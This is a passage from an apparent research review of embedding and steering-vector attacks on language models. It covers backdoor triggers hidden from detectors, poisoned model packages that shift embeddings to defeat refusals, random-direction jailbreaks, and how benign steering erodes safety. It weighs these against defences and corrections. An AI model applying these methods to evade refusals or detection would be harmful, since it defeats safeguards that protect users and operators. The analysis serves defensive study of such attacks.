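To examine what different observers could detect, Yan, Li and colleagues then compared the model's internal processing of prompts with and without the trigger. They used one measure based on patterns in its hidden states and another based on how sensitive each layer was to the input. The differences were much smaller for EmbedX than for a version of the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*: 0.24 against 0.88 on the first measure, and 0.23 against 8.74 on the second. However, EmbedX's training penalised these two differences, so the low scores show that the penalty worked, but an observer using another measure might still find a difference. To repeat the comparison, the observer would also need prompts that contain the trigger.

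A second observer read only the typed text and flagged any word whose removal lowered the perplexity. This filter found 73.7 per cent of the triggers in one dataset, where they included a misspelling and a rare word, but only 18.2 per cent in another, where they were common words. It also raised false alarms on 11 to 21 per cent of clean texts. A backdoor with a fixed common word as its trigger would look the same to this filter, so the low detection rate for common words is not evidence for using vectors. The objection that substitutions raise perplexity applies to strange strings, which an attacker can often avoid.

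Two further defences did better in some conditions. Removing tokens with unusual input embeddings reduced the attack's success rate to between 72 and 86 per cent and lowered the model's accuracy by at most three percentage points. The other defence, TextGuard, trains several classifiers on different parts of each sentence and combines their votes. The attack succeeded against it 62 per cent of the time with one trigger word and every time with three. Here the vector did help with concealment, because it made extra triggers easy to add.

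### What the attacker gives up

An attacker can't paste a vector into a chat window as they could a text prompt. A prompt found on one model may also work on another, whereas a vector may not even have the right number of entries for a different model. When Schwinn and colleagues converted their vectors to text by replacing each one with the nearest token, the attack stopped working, as it does in the toy vocabulary.

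The researchers did find an indirect way to turn the attack back into text. They asked a Llama 2 model under attack to write prompts that might get past a refusal, which it declined to do when not under attack. These prompts had a success rate of 43.6 per cent on requests that the researchers had not used to fit the vectors. They generated 200 prompts for each request, so this figure also depends on many attempts, and a filter can examine each prompt because it is visible text.

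Leaving the typed text unchanged can even work against the attacker. Suppose the cooking assistant's operator also runs a separate filter that blocks any prompt containing the word "wine". The "vino" rule might get a prompt past this filter if it replaced the word before the filter ran. A vector added later to the input embedding of "wine" would not, because the filter would still find "wine" in the prompt. The vector hides the change to the request, but not the request itself or the reply. Zhang and colleagues concede that a filter on the model's output could still catch harmful answers.

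The change also has to exist somewhere outside the prompt. Yuan and colleagues put it in the package's extra code file, while in EmbedX it is in the weights and the input embeddings of the trigger words. An intruder on a running server might keep the vector only in memory, but would still need code to add it. Inspecting a vector therefore requires access to the machine or its files, whereas any user can read a word substitution.

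Some attackers use a model's vectors but put only text in the input. *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (Cahyono, 2026) uses hidden states to decide which words of a request to change, so the result is ordinary text fitted to its context instead of a fixed substitution. Attackers can also keep a prompt looking the same on screen without using a vector. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses characters that a screen doesn't display but that still change the tokens the model receives.

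## How far can an added vector change a model's behaviour?

In 2023, Wang and Shu ran an early test of steering as an attack, adding steering vectors to the hidden states of two open chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B. They tried to undo four results of safety training: truthful answers, inoffensive language, even-handed treatment of social groups and refusal of harmful requests. Each vector was the average difference between the chat model's hidden states and those of a model with weaker safety training.

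| Measure | Llama 2, before and after | Vicuna, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both truthful and informative | 65.5% → 55.3% | 29.4% → 25.2% |
| Toxic replies to sentences about minority groups | 2.7% → 83.0% | 35.3% → 94.4% |
| Average sentiment towards the people described (−1 to 1) | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.17 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 75.6% → 48.3% | 81.9% → 1.7% |

Truthfulness fell by only four to ten points, while Llama 2 went from rarely giving toxic replies to usually giving them. The drop in average sentiment is hard to interpret because the model may just be writing more negatively about everyone. On Llama 2, the sentiment gap between American actors and actresses widened from 0.035 to 0.093, but both scores fell by more than half a point.

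Refusal rates depend on the form of the prompt. When Wang and Shu asked the models to choose between two supplied answers, refusals fell from 76 to 23 per cent on Llama 2 and from 96 to 54 per cent on Vicuna. This made Llama 2 the less resistant model, the reverse of the result with ordinary prompts. Wang and Shu counted refusals by looking for set phrases, and they concede that a reply without such a phrase may still be useless. For example, when they asked for a program that writes spam emails, the steered model produced a plainly poor one.

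The vector did not consistently beat text attacks either. Llama 2 refused 16 per cent of requests under the best of three text attacks and 48 per cent under the vector. Vicuna refused about 2 per cent under both. The comparison is rough, since it lists a 99 per cent refusal rate for Llama 2 under another text attack, which is higher than the rate Wang and Shu measured with no attack. They seem to have taken the figures for text attacks from an earlier paper.

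### How behaviour changes with steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, examined why too much strength spoils a steered reply, first in a simplified model and then in experiments. The simplified model has no layers. It turns a hidden state straight into token scores, and it has learned the probabilities in its training texts exactly. Adding αv to the hidden state then adds αM(z) to the score of each token z, where

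M(z) = average log p(z | text with the concept) − average log p(z | text without it)

M(z) is large for a token that is much more likely when the concept is present. After the softmax, the steered probability of z is

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token gains probability while its M is above the current average for the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. But steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average. Most tokens sooner or later fall below it and start to lose.

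Suppose that someone steers a model towards joy and asks how a concert was. The model has three possible first words, "fine", "good" and "ecstatic", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2. (These numbers are invented.)

| Steering strength α | "fine" | "good" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6% | 94% |

As the added vector gets stronger, the word "good" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it fits the vector's concept. At high strength, the model nearly always outputs the most extreme word.

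Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, for small α, steering increases the model's average error in predicting its training text in proportion to α². Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the added error, but a small enough strength adds almost none. Real models also rescale hidden states to a standard size at several points. Once αv is much longer than the original state, the rescaled state retains little information from the prompt, and in the limit the model predicts the same next token whatever the prompt was.

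The experiments covered 11 models, with a few million to several billion weights, and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. As α grew, the share of replies that showed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred when the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, which led to broken text. On a million tokens of web text, the prediction error rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. This error measures general prediction, so its rise doesn't show that a steered model gets worse at every task.

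Over-steered models also fail in different ways. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some models repeated a single word, such as "contentment", which gave them a low perplexity. Others wrote incoherent text with a very high perplexity, and Qwen 2.5 switched to Chinese. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a model was given conflicting instructions about whether to write in the present or the past tense. Steering it strongly towards the present suppressed the past tense, but the reply came out partly in the future tense and lost its point. Increasing the strength does not necessarily help. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that changing a model's language depended on combining the right layer and strength.

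All of these results concern hidden states, but two attacks on input embeddings follow a similar course.

### Shifting one coordinate of one word

Yuan and colleagues' Search-based Embedding Poisoning attack adds a number to one coordinate of the input embedding of the most harmful word in a request. It varies the number until a classifier labels a reply as harmful.

Their pilot study on Llama 2 had found that the model's replies went from refusals, through a mixed range, to irrelevant or broken text. The same three stages appeared in all ten randomly chosen coordinates, for both positive and negative shifts. They call the sequence linear and predictable, but one can predict only the order of the stages, not what the model will write at a particular shift.

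The main test used 150 harmful requests, 100 from the public collection JailbreakBench and 50 from HarmBench. The six models had between 7 and 13 billion weights. The researchers ran the test at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

| Model | Success at temperature 1 | Attempts per request | Success at temperature 0 | Attempts per request |
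|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 17 | 87.0% | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 12 | 62.3% | 121 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0% | 36 | 71.7% | 61 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.3% | 8 | 89.3% | 55 |
| Gemma 7B | 82.7% | 167 | 62.1% | 285 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 10 | 93.9% | 33 |
| Average | 96.43% | 42 | 77.72% | 106 |

The headline result, 96.43 per cent at temperature 1, is the share of requests for which the search eventually found one reply that the classifier accepted. It is not the rate at which a shifted embedding produces a harmful answer.

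### Would the model have answered anyway?

If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten and its attempts are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of answering at least once in 20 attempts. An experiment that combines a shift with repeated random sampling therefore needs a control, in which the researchers send the same request to the unmodified model just as often. Yuan and colleagues' main evaluation has no such control. They acknowledge that randomness helps the attack, and the fall from 96 to 78 per cent at temperature 0 gives some idea of how much. An unmodified model gives the same reply every time at temperature 0, so repetition can't help. But some models may still answer some of these requests, so the 78 per cent also needs a baseline.

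In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) measured a baseline on six unmodified models. They sent each model the 100 JailbreakBench requests, 20 times each at a temperature of 0.7, and counted the requests that drew at least one unsafe reply. The share was 8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 56 per cent for GLM-4 9B and 99 per cent for Mistral 7B. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers read every one it labelled unsafe.

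On these figures, repeated attempts are enough to explain the success of Search-based Embedding Poisoning on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the shift probably made a large difference, since the attack reached 99.3 per cent with about 12 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, temperatures and partly different requests, so comparing them can't give the exact size of the effect. Leaving out a baseline can be misleading, as Dubey and colleagues' own results show. All five existing attacks they ran on Mistral 7B had a lower success rate than no attack, including the one from *Soft Prompt Threats*, which reached 70 per cent.

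Dubey and colleagues also tested their own attack, which adds random noise to the input embeddings of the whole prompt. The attack draws new noise for each attempt, with no chosen direction. It produced at least one unsafe reply to every request on all six models. This 100 per cent success rate is generous, because some requests took more than the baseline's 20 runs and the researchers counted partial answers as unsafe. But on Llama 3.1 8B the rate rose from 8 per cent in the baseline to 100 per cent, too large a difference for a few extra runs to explain.

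Yuan and colleagues suggest that the shifts in their attack move a harmful component of the embedding out of the range that safety training covers, while leaving the meaning intact. Random noise also works, which makes a simpler explanation plausible. Many disturbances of a suitable size may make a refusal less certain, so that the model may comply after repeated attempts. This would also explain why ten coordinates picked at random all gave similar results.

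The classifier is another weak point. Yuan and colleagues combined three checks: a list of refusal phrases, HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that labels unsafe text. The search stopped as soon as a reply passed all three, and that reply counted as a success. Requiring agreement should reduce errors. For example, only HarmBench's classifier tended to mark a request for tips on manipulating slot machines as harmful. But repeated attempts raise the risk of a false success, as in *Soft Prompt Threats*, and no separate judge or human reader confirmed the successes in the main test.

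### From the search to the victim's machine

The tampered package acts only on a prepared list of requests, each stored with the shift that worked for it in the search. The 96.43 per cent success rate therefore applies to those requests. The rate for real users also depends on how many of their requests the list covers.

Even for a listed request, the user may not get the harmful answer. At temperature 1, the stored shift worked at least once during the search, perhaps on the fortieth attempt and partly by luck, but it may fail when the model samples a new answer for the user. Yuan and colleagues report the success rate during the search, not the rate when someone later uses a stored shift, which matters more to a victim. At temperature 0, the same shift should give the same answer again, so the 77.72 per cent is a better guide to what a user would get.

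### How large is an "imperceptible" shift?

Yuan and colleagues describe their shifts as imperceptible. The shifts don't appear in the text, so this description only matters for an observer who inspects the vectors. That observer would need to know what values the coordinates normally take. The paper's main text reports average shifts but not these normal values.

At temperature 1, the average successful shift in a single embedding coordinate ranged from 0.12 on Llama 3.1 8B to 45.48 on Gemma 7B. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides a rough comparison from BERT-tiny, a very small language model with 30,522 tokens. For half of these tokens, replacing the input embedding with that of the nearest other token changes no coordinate by more than 0.106. A shift of 0.12 is therefore about as large as the biggest coordinate change in a typical swap between neighbouring tokens,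 and 45.48 is more than 400 times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the attack's relative size, because a swap changes many coordinates and the attack changes only one.

The effect of an added vector is also uncertain because models use different scales. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, the final hidden states have a length of about 140 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 300 and 330 in Qwen 2.5 7B. These are hidden states, not input embeddings, but they show why one can't judge vector length by the same standard in different models.

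The pilot study gives better evidence because it concerns one of the attacked models. When the researchers shifted one coordinate of every token in a request to Llama 2, a shift of no more than 3 moved the model from refusal to irrelevant or broken replies. In the main test at temperature 0, the average successful shift on Llama 2 was 17.04, although it applied only to the harmful words. A change of that size in one coordinate is hard to call small. The averages also exclude every request on which the search failed, which is probably why Gemma's average at temperature 0 is lower, at 15.54, even though the attack was harder there. The shift on Llama 3.1 8B may well be small relative to normal values. Accepting the claim for Gemma 7B would require a comparison with that model's own embeddings.

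### Lowering a toxicity score

Zhang and colleagues chose the direction of their change more deliberately. Their attack, ETTA (Embedding Transformation Toxicity Attenuation), calculates a toxicity score from a word's input embedding. If the score is high, ETTA changes the embedding to lower it, in a way meant to preserve the rest of the word's meaning.

The idea came from an experiment with 100 words in the sentence "Write a tutorial on how to make a …". Fifty of them made Llama 2 refuse, and fifty, such as "cake" and "bike", did not. When the researchers grouped the embeddings without using these labels, the two groups largely matched the two sets, with an agreement of 0.813 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the labels separated the sets with 97.5 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence, and it is of little value unless the accuracy was measured on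 words that the classifier had not seen. The researchers had compressed each embedding to 50 numbers, and a flat boundary can perfectly separate 100 randomly labelled points in 50 dimensions more than half of the time.

ETTA's average success rate of 88.61 per cent comes from testing five models, with 3 to 13 billion weights, on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection that earlier attack studies also used. Rates ranged from 84.81 per cent on Llama 3.2 3B to 95.19 per cent on Gemma 2 9B. The success rate again rose with the number of attempts allowed per request, from 60.96 per cent with at most 20 attempts to 90.10 per cent with 70.

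In the main test, GPT-4o both guided the search and graded the replies, which could have raised the success rate. When Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the guide instead, the rate was still 85.61 per cent. If GPT-4o also graded those replies, its double role explains only a small part of the result. The rate fell much further with poorer guides, to 66.08 per cent with a small Llama model and 36 per cent with a list of keywords.

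Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ETTA beat the next-best attack by 11.34 percentage points, but they also report that the success rate varied by 12.4 per cent when they retrained the scoring component from different random starting values. This variation makes it less certain that ETTA is the better attack.

ETTA also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 5.63 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and by 7.77 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. Gemma 2 9B, the model on which the attack succeeded most often, lost the most, with drops of 11.3 points on TruthfulQA and 15.1 on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues consider the average losses modest, but an operator who compared the package with the original model on MMLU could notice them. The losses came from changing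 only 3.2 per cent of the tokens in the test questions.

Search-based Embedding Poisoning should avoid this problem, because it doesn't change any prompt that isn't on its list. Yuan and colleagues claim that it preserves ordinary performance, but their main evaluation includes no benchmark that measures this.

Some of ETTA's failures were harmless. When asked for lessons in illegal tax avoidance, one model listed similar instructions, such as teaching people to file their taxes correctly and to keep accurate records, apparently because it treated the altered request as a pattern to continue. This happened in 0.7 per cent of 2,000 cases.

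### Results against defences

Both teams tested SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the results. Both teams tested enhanced safety finetuning, which trains the model on a few hundred more examples about safety. Zhang and colleagues also tested prompt adversarial tuning, which puts optimised text before the user's prompt to encourage refusals.

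| Defence | Success of Search-based Embedding Poisoning | Success of ETTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.43% | 88.61% |
| SmoothLLM | 97.33% | 60.15% |
| Enhanced safety finetuning | 77.22% | 77.39% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning | Not tested | 49.08% |

SmoothLLM appears useless against the first attack and fairly useful against the second, but the two were tested differently. Yuan and colleagues let their attack search separately on each of ten altered copies of a request and counted a success if about half of the copies produced harmful replies. They acknowledge that this gave the attack more chances. On Gemma 7B, the success rate rose from 82.67 to 100 per cent with SmoothLLM. An attack that uses a stored list would not get these extra chances, because it would have to find a match for a request whose characters had changed.

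The effect of enhanced safety finetuning varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. It reduced the first attack's success rate from 99 to 45 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98 to 53 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than four percentage points on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Yuan and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack's success rate stays above 90 per cent against strengthened models, but this is true of only three of the six models under this defence.

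Prompt adversarial tuning was the most effective defence against ETTA, although it only adds text to the prompt and does not change the embeddings of the user's words. The prompt's contents can therefore affect how well an attack works even when the attack does not alter the prompt. An operator could add such text without knowing that the model package had been altered. With this defence, ETTA still succeeded on about half of the requests, and no defence in either study stopped an attack.

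### The size and age of the models

Neither attack on input embeddings was tested on a model with more than 13 billion weights, and several of the models date from 2023. Wang and Shu steered the larger Llama 2 70B but measured only its truthfulness. Its share of truthful and informative answers fell by 10 to 12 points, about as much as for the smaller versions. Dubey and colleagues published their study in October 2026 but used only models from earlier years, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights.

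Newer models don't necessarily refuse more reliably. SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model from 2025, gave an unsafe reply to 97 per cent of the requests in Dubey and colleagues' baseline, while the older Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 8 per cent. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model either. Schwinn and colleagues reported success on every request with Llama 3 70B, though the doubts about their judge apply here too, and removing the refusal direction worked on models with up to 72 billion weights. But both large-model results come from other kinds of attack on models from 2024 or earlier, so it is still unclear how well a small shift to input embeddings would work on a large model from 2026.

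## Can steering meant for a harmless purpose weaken safety?

Operators also steer models for ordinary reasons, such as getting replies in a particular format. If such steering makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, a drop in refusals doesn't prove that anybody attacked it.

A drop in refusals is weaker evidence of an attack if honest steering often causes one too. As an invented example, suppose that one shared steering vector in 100 is malicious, and that 90 per cent of malicious vectors and 20 per cent of honest ones noticeably weaken refusals. Among 10,000 vectors, 90 malicious ones and 1,980 honest ones would fail a safety test for this, so only about 4 per cent of the failures would be malicious. The user should reject a vector that fails either way, but the test can't show whether its maker meant harm, and a malicious maker could claim the damage was accidental. To investigate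 further, the user could compute a vector for the same purpose from other texts and see whether it does similar damage.

The main experiments on this question all add vectors to hidden states, not to input embeddings.

### Compliance and formatting

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) consider a company that steers its own model to make it more useful, while attackers can only send prompts. They tested two vectors on three open chat models. The first, a compliance vector, is meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. They computed it from 100 harmless instructions, pairing each with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. They computed the second from requests with and without an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

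Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 69 to 81 per cent. But both vectors also made all three models answer more of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, even though the researchers sent them undisguised. With the JSON vector, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 0 to 11.5 per cent. With the compliance vector, the rate on Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 2 to 38.5 per cent. That model already refused only 2 per cent of harmless requests, so an operator would have gained very little from the vector.

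The compliance vector is a debatable example of harmless steering. Xiong and colleagues found a direction that separates refusals from compliant replies and then reversed it, so the vector is designed to reduce refusals, even though every instruction used to create it was harmless. The JSON vector is better evidence because its purpose is unrelated to refusal.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, both vectors also helped automated text attacks, which keep rewriting a harmful request in response to the model's replies.

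| Text attack | Harmful requests | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition-of-Principles | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |

The two tests with 50 requests provide little evidence about the JSON vector's effect, since the increases were three requests in one and two in the other. In the larger test, the increase was 47 requests.

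### An audit of six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of behaviours on six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They made the vectors with the contrastive method that Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2. They sent each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, either alone or with one of two simple attack templates. One template forbids apologies and other phrases typical of refusals, and the other makes the model begin with a set sentence.

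The most striking example is Qwen 2.5 14B, which answered 4 per cent of the harmful requests without steering. With steering towards "self-awareness", which concerns whether a model recognises that it is a language model, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Adding a simple attack raised it to 80 per cent.

This example is far from typical. Without a template, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the average absolute change across all behaviours and strengths was 3.3 points without a template and 15 to 21 points with one. Steering meant for a harmless purpose may therefore look safe until somebody combines it with an attack that would otherwise have been weak.

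Some vectors made the models safer. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the attack success rate, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also lowered it, but made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A behaviour's name is therefore a poor predictor of how steering towards it affects safety. Few operators would want some of these behaviours, such as hallucination, so the audit is better evidence about steering in general than about steering for useful purposes.

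Larger Qwen models tended to change more. The average changes with the two templates were 1.4 and 3.3 points on the 3-billion-parameter model, and 12.7 and 17.9 points on the 32-billion-parameter model. However, the 14-billion-parameter model changed more than the largest one under the set-sentence template.

### Random directions

Even steering in a random direction can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several open models this way. The models answered none of the harmful requests without steering and between 1 and 13 per cent with it, depending on the model and the request. Repeated sampling can't explain the increase, because the models always picked the most likely next token. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so they didn't inflate the figures.

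In the larger experiment, the researchers tried 1,000 random vectors on each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.6 per cent of the time on average and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8 per cent. Llama's rate was 13 per cent for requests about fraud or deception, but only 0.1 per cent for those about economic harm. The vectors added to Llama were three-quarters as long as its average hidden state at that layer, yet its accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1 per cent, so an operator who checked only this benchmark would probably not notice anything wrong.

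Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions that represent recognisable concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a hidden state into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Steering with a feature for Portuguese made Llama 3.1 8B reply in Portuguese, but also made it comply with a harmful request it had previously refused. Of 1,000 features, 817 got the model to answer at least one of 100 harmful requests, and 353 got it to answer at least five. The most effective feature, which concerned verbs such as "might" and "could", got it to answer 35.

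On average, the features succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time, the same as random vectors. This comparison may make the features look safer than they are, because the researchers added them at a later layer, where random steering had less effect. On a single request, with the layer and strength matched, the features were one to four points less safe than random vectors.

A feature that works on one request often fails on another, so short safety tests are unreliable. If a vector gets a model to answer 5 of 100 harmful requests, someone who tests ten of them at random has a 58 per cent chance of seeing only refusals. An attacker can also exploit random directions. Korznikov and colleagues combined 20 random vectors that had each got the model to answer the same request, and the combined vector weakened refusals of other requests.

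### A vector from a badly trained model

Training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can cause this in a model without that training. They trained a copy of a model to write insecure code, ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 coding requests, and used the average difference between their hidden states as a steering vector for the original.

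On StrongREJECT, the original Qwen 3.5 27B gave no coherent harmful answers, while the copy gave them to 19.8 per cent of requests and the steered original gave them to 23.3 per cent. The gap between the copy and the steered original was larger on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rates were 0.6 and 20.5 per cent. Steering too strongly again made the replies incoherent. At the highest strength on the Qwen model, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count, and none of those was harmful.

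This study is weak evidence about harmless steering, because the vector comes from deliberately bad training. Vectors from a model trained on secure code caused no comparable rise. The tests also use openly harmful requests, so they measure weakened refusals, whereas emergent misalignment usually means bad behaviour in reply to innocent questions. But the study does show how an honest user could be misled. The 6,000 texts contained only the coding requests, not the insecure answers, so reading them would not reveal what was wrong with the vector.

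### Overlap with the refusal direction

The usual explanation for accidental damage is geometric. Suppose that a model refuses when a weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden state, w·h, is above some threshold. Steering changes that sum to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

If α is positive and w·v is negative, refusal becomes less likely, whatever the purpose of v.

Li and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction. On five of the six models, vectors pointing against the refusal direction tended to raise the attack success rate and vectors pointing along it tended to lower it, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. There was no clear relationship on the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B. These figures come from tests with the set-sentence template, where the effect was clearest.

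If overlap causes the damage, removing it should restore safety. With r as the refusal direction scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

v' = v − (v·r)r

This correction reduced the average change in the attack success rate by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. The overlap therefore causes only a small part of that change, even though it predicts much of the difference between vectors.

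Some of this mismatch may come from how Li and colleagues calculated the correlation. For each vector, they subtracted the attack success rate at the strongest negative setting from the rate at the strongest positive one. If a vector raised the rate by 20 points in both directions, the difference would be zero. The correlation therefore misses damage that occurs whether one adds or subtracts the vector.

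The effect of random vectors on safety is also hard to explain by overlap. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues also found similarities near zero for harmful autoencoder features.

Li and colleagues offer two reasons why damage remains after the correction. The model may have other refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or later layers may turn what is left of the vector into a push against refusal. Xiong and colleagues emphasise the first few tokens of the reply, where the model would normally begin a refusal and where steering changed its predictions most in their tests. If a reply has to open with a JSON bracket, it can't open with "Sorry", and the model may continue with an answer instead. They also report that about 60 per cent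 of steered harmful prompts moved into the region of harmless ones on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of hidden states, but this is weaker evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

A toy case shows how a second refusal direction could go unnoticed. Suppose that hidden states have three numbers. The first sets the format of the reply, and the model refuses if the second and third add up to more than 3. Harmful requests average (0, 2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0, 2). Subtracting one average from the other gives a refusal direction that involves only the second number. The third matters just as much, but it is the same for both kinds of request and disappears in the subtraction. A JSON vector happens to be (4, −1, −2). (All of these numbers are invented.)

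| Vector added to a harmful request | Steered hidden state | Second plus third number | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 2, 2) | 4 | Refusal |
| JSON vector (4, −1, −2) | (4, 1, 0) | 1 | Harmful answer in JSON |
| The same without the refusal direction (4, 0, −2) | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | Harmful answer in JSON |
| The same without the direction (0, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 2) | 4 | Refusal in JSON |

### Learning which direction to remove

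Two members of the same team later searched for a direction like the one in the last row. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start with an ordinary steering vector and adjust a second direction until removing it from the vector restores refusals. They measure the loss of refusals as

Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

where s runs over a small set of tokens typical of refusals. The unsteered model gives each token the probability p(s), and the model steered with the corrected vector gives it q(s). If the probability of "Sorry" falls from 80 to 40 per cent, its term is 0.55. If it rises to 90 per cent, the term is −0.09, so the search also favours corrections that make the model refuse more than it did originally.

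Minimising this sum alone could produce a model that refuses everything, so the method sets two limits. On prompts about the steered behaviour, the model's predictions must stay close to those under the original vector. The model must also be no more likely to refuse harmless requests than it is without steering. The search gives more weight to a limit while the current solution breaks it.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. They used JailbreakBench requests without an attack and with each of six text attacks. The search had used only three of the six attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets.

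| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45 per cent of the average increase on Qwen 2.5 14B but only about 15 per cent on the other two models. Removing the learned direction brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama close to its unsteered rate. Removing the learned direction also worked against the three new attacks. Averaged over the behaviours, every attack at every tested strength did at most 4.6 points better than on the unsteered model, whereas the original vectors had added as many as 47.7 points.

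On Llama 3.1 8B, both adding and subtracting the original vectors weakened safety. This is a problem for the simple geometric explanation, under which pushing one way along a single refusal direction should weaken refusals and pushing the other way should strengthen them.

The correction mostly preserved the intended effect. The steered behaviour averaged 105 per cent of its original strength on Qwen 2.5 7B, 113 per cent on Llama and 88 per cent on Qwen 2.5 14B. On the 14B model, it fell to about 75 per cent when the vector was added rather than subtracted. Li and Kasneci suggest that the values above 100 per cent arise because the removed part had been weakening the behaviour. Another possible reason is that their general formula scales the corrected vector back to its original length, which would strengthen what remains, though their formula for a single direction omits this step.

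Compared with the original vectors, refusals rose by at most half a percentage point on ordinary harmless requests and by up to 4.2 points on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The larger increase occurred partly because the original vectors had made Llama refuse fewer of these requests than usual.

Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's harm to safety can be separated from its useful effect, but some of their results suggest that the separation is incomplete. When they dropped both limits for the corrigibility vector on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the corrigibility score fell by more than four points on a ten-point scale. Removing two learned directions instead of one from the power-seeking vector on Qwen 2.5 7B more than halved its intended effect. A corrected vector can also lower the attack success rate below the unsteered level, so the correction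 may offset some of the damage without removing all of its causes.

A simpler remedy is to include harmful prompts among the texts used to compute the vector. Xiong and colleagues found in a preliminary test that this reduced the side effects of compliance steering while keeping its benefits. They advise operators to test the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers change.

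Neither remedy requires the user to know whether the damage was deliberate. However, both teams tested vectors they had made without trying to weaken safety, so it is unclear whether Li and Kasneci's correction would also repair a vector that someone had deliberately rotated against the refusal direction.

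## What does "stealthy" mean, and how is it measured?

Stealth depends on the attack, the observer and the test. For example, an added vector that a chatbot's customers can't see may be obvious to an operator who reads the server's startup options.

Stealth also has to be measured against a clean system. For someone deciding whether to trust a shared steering vector, that system should be a model steered by a benign vector with the same purpose, not an unsteered model. All steering changes hidden states, so a test that only separates steered models from unsteered ones can't show whether a vector is malicious.

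### Guessing which system is clean

Cryptographers define undetectability through a guessing game, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies to classifiers. A referee tosses a coin and gives the observer either a clean model or one with a backdoor, and the observer guesses which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time. A common way to measure how much better an observer does is

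advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

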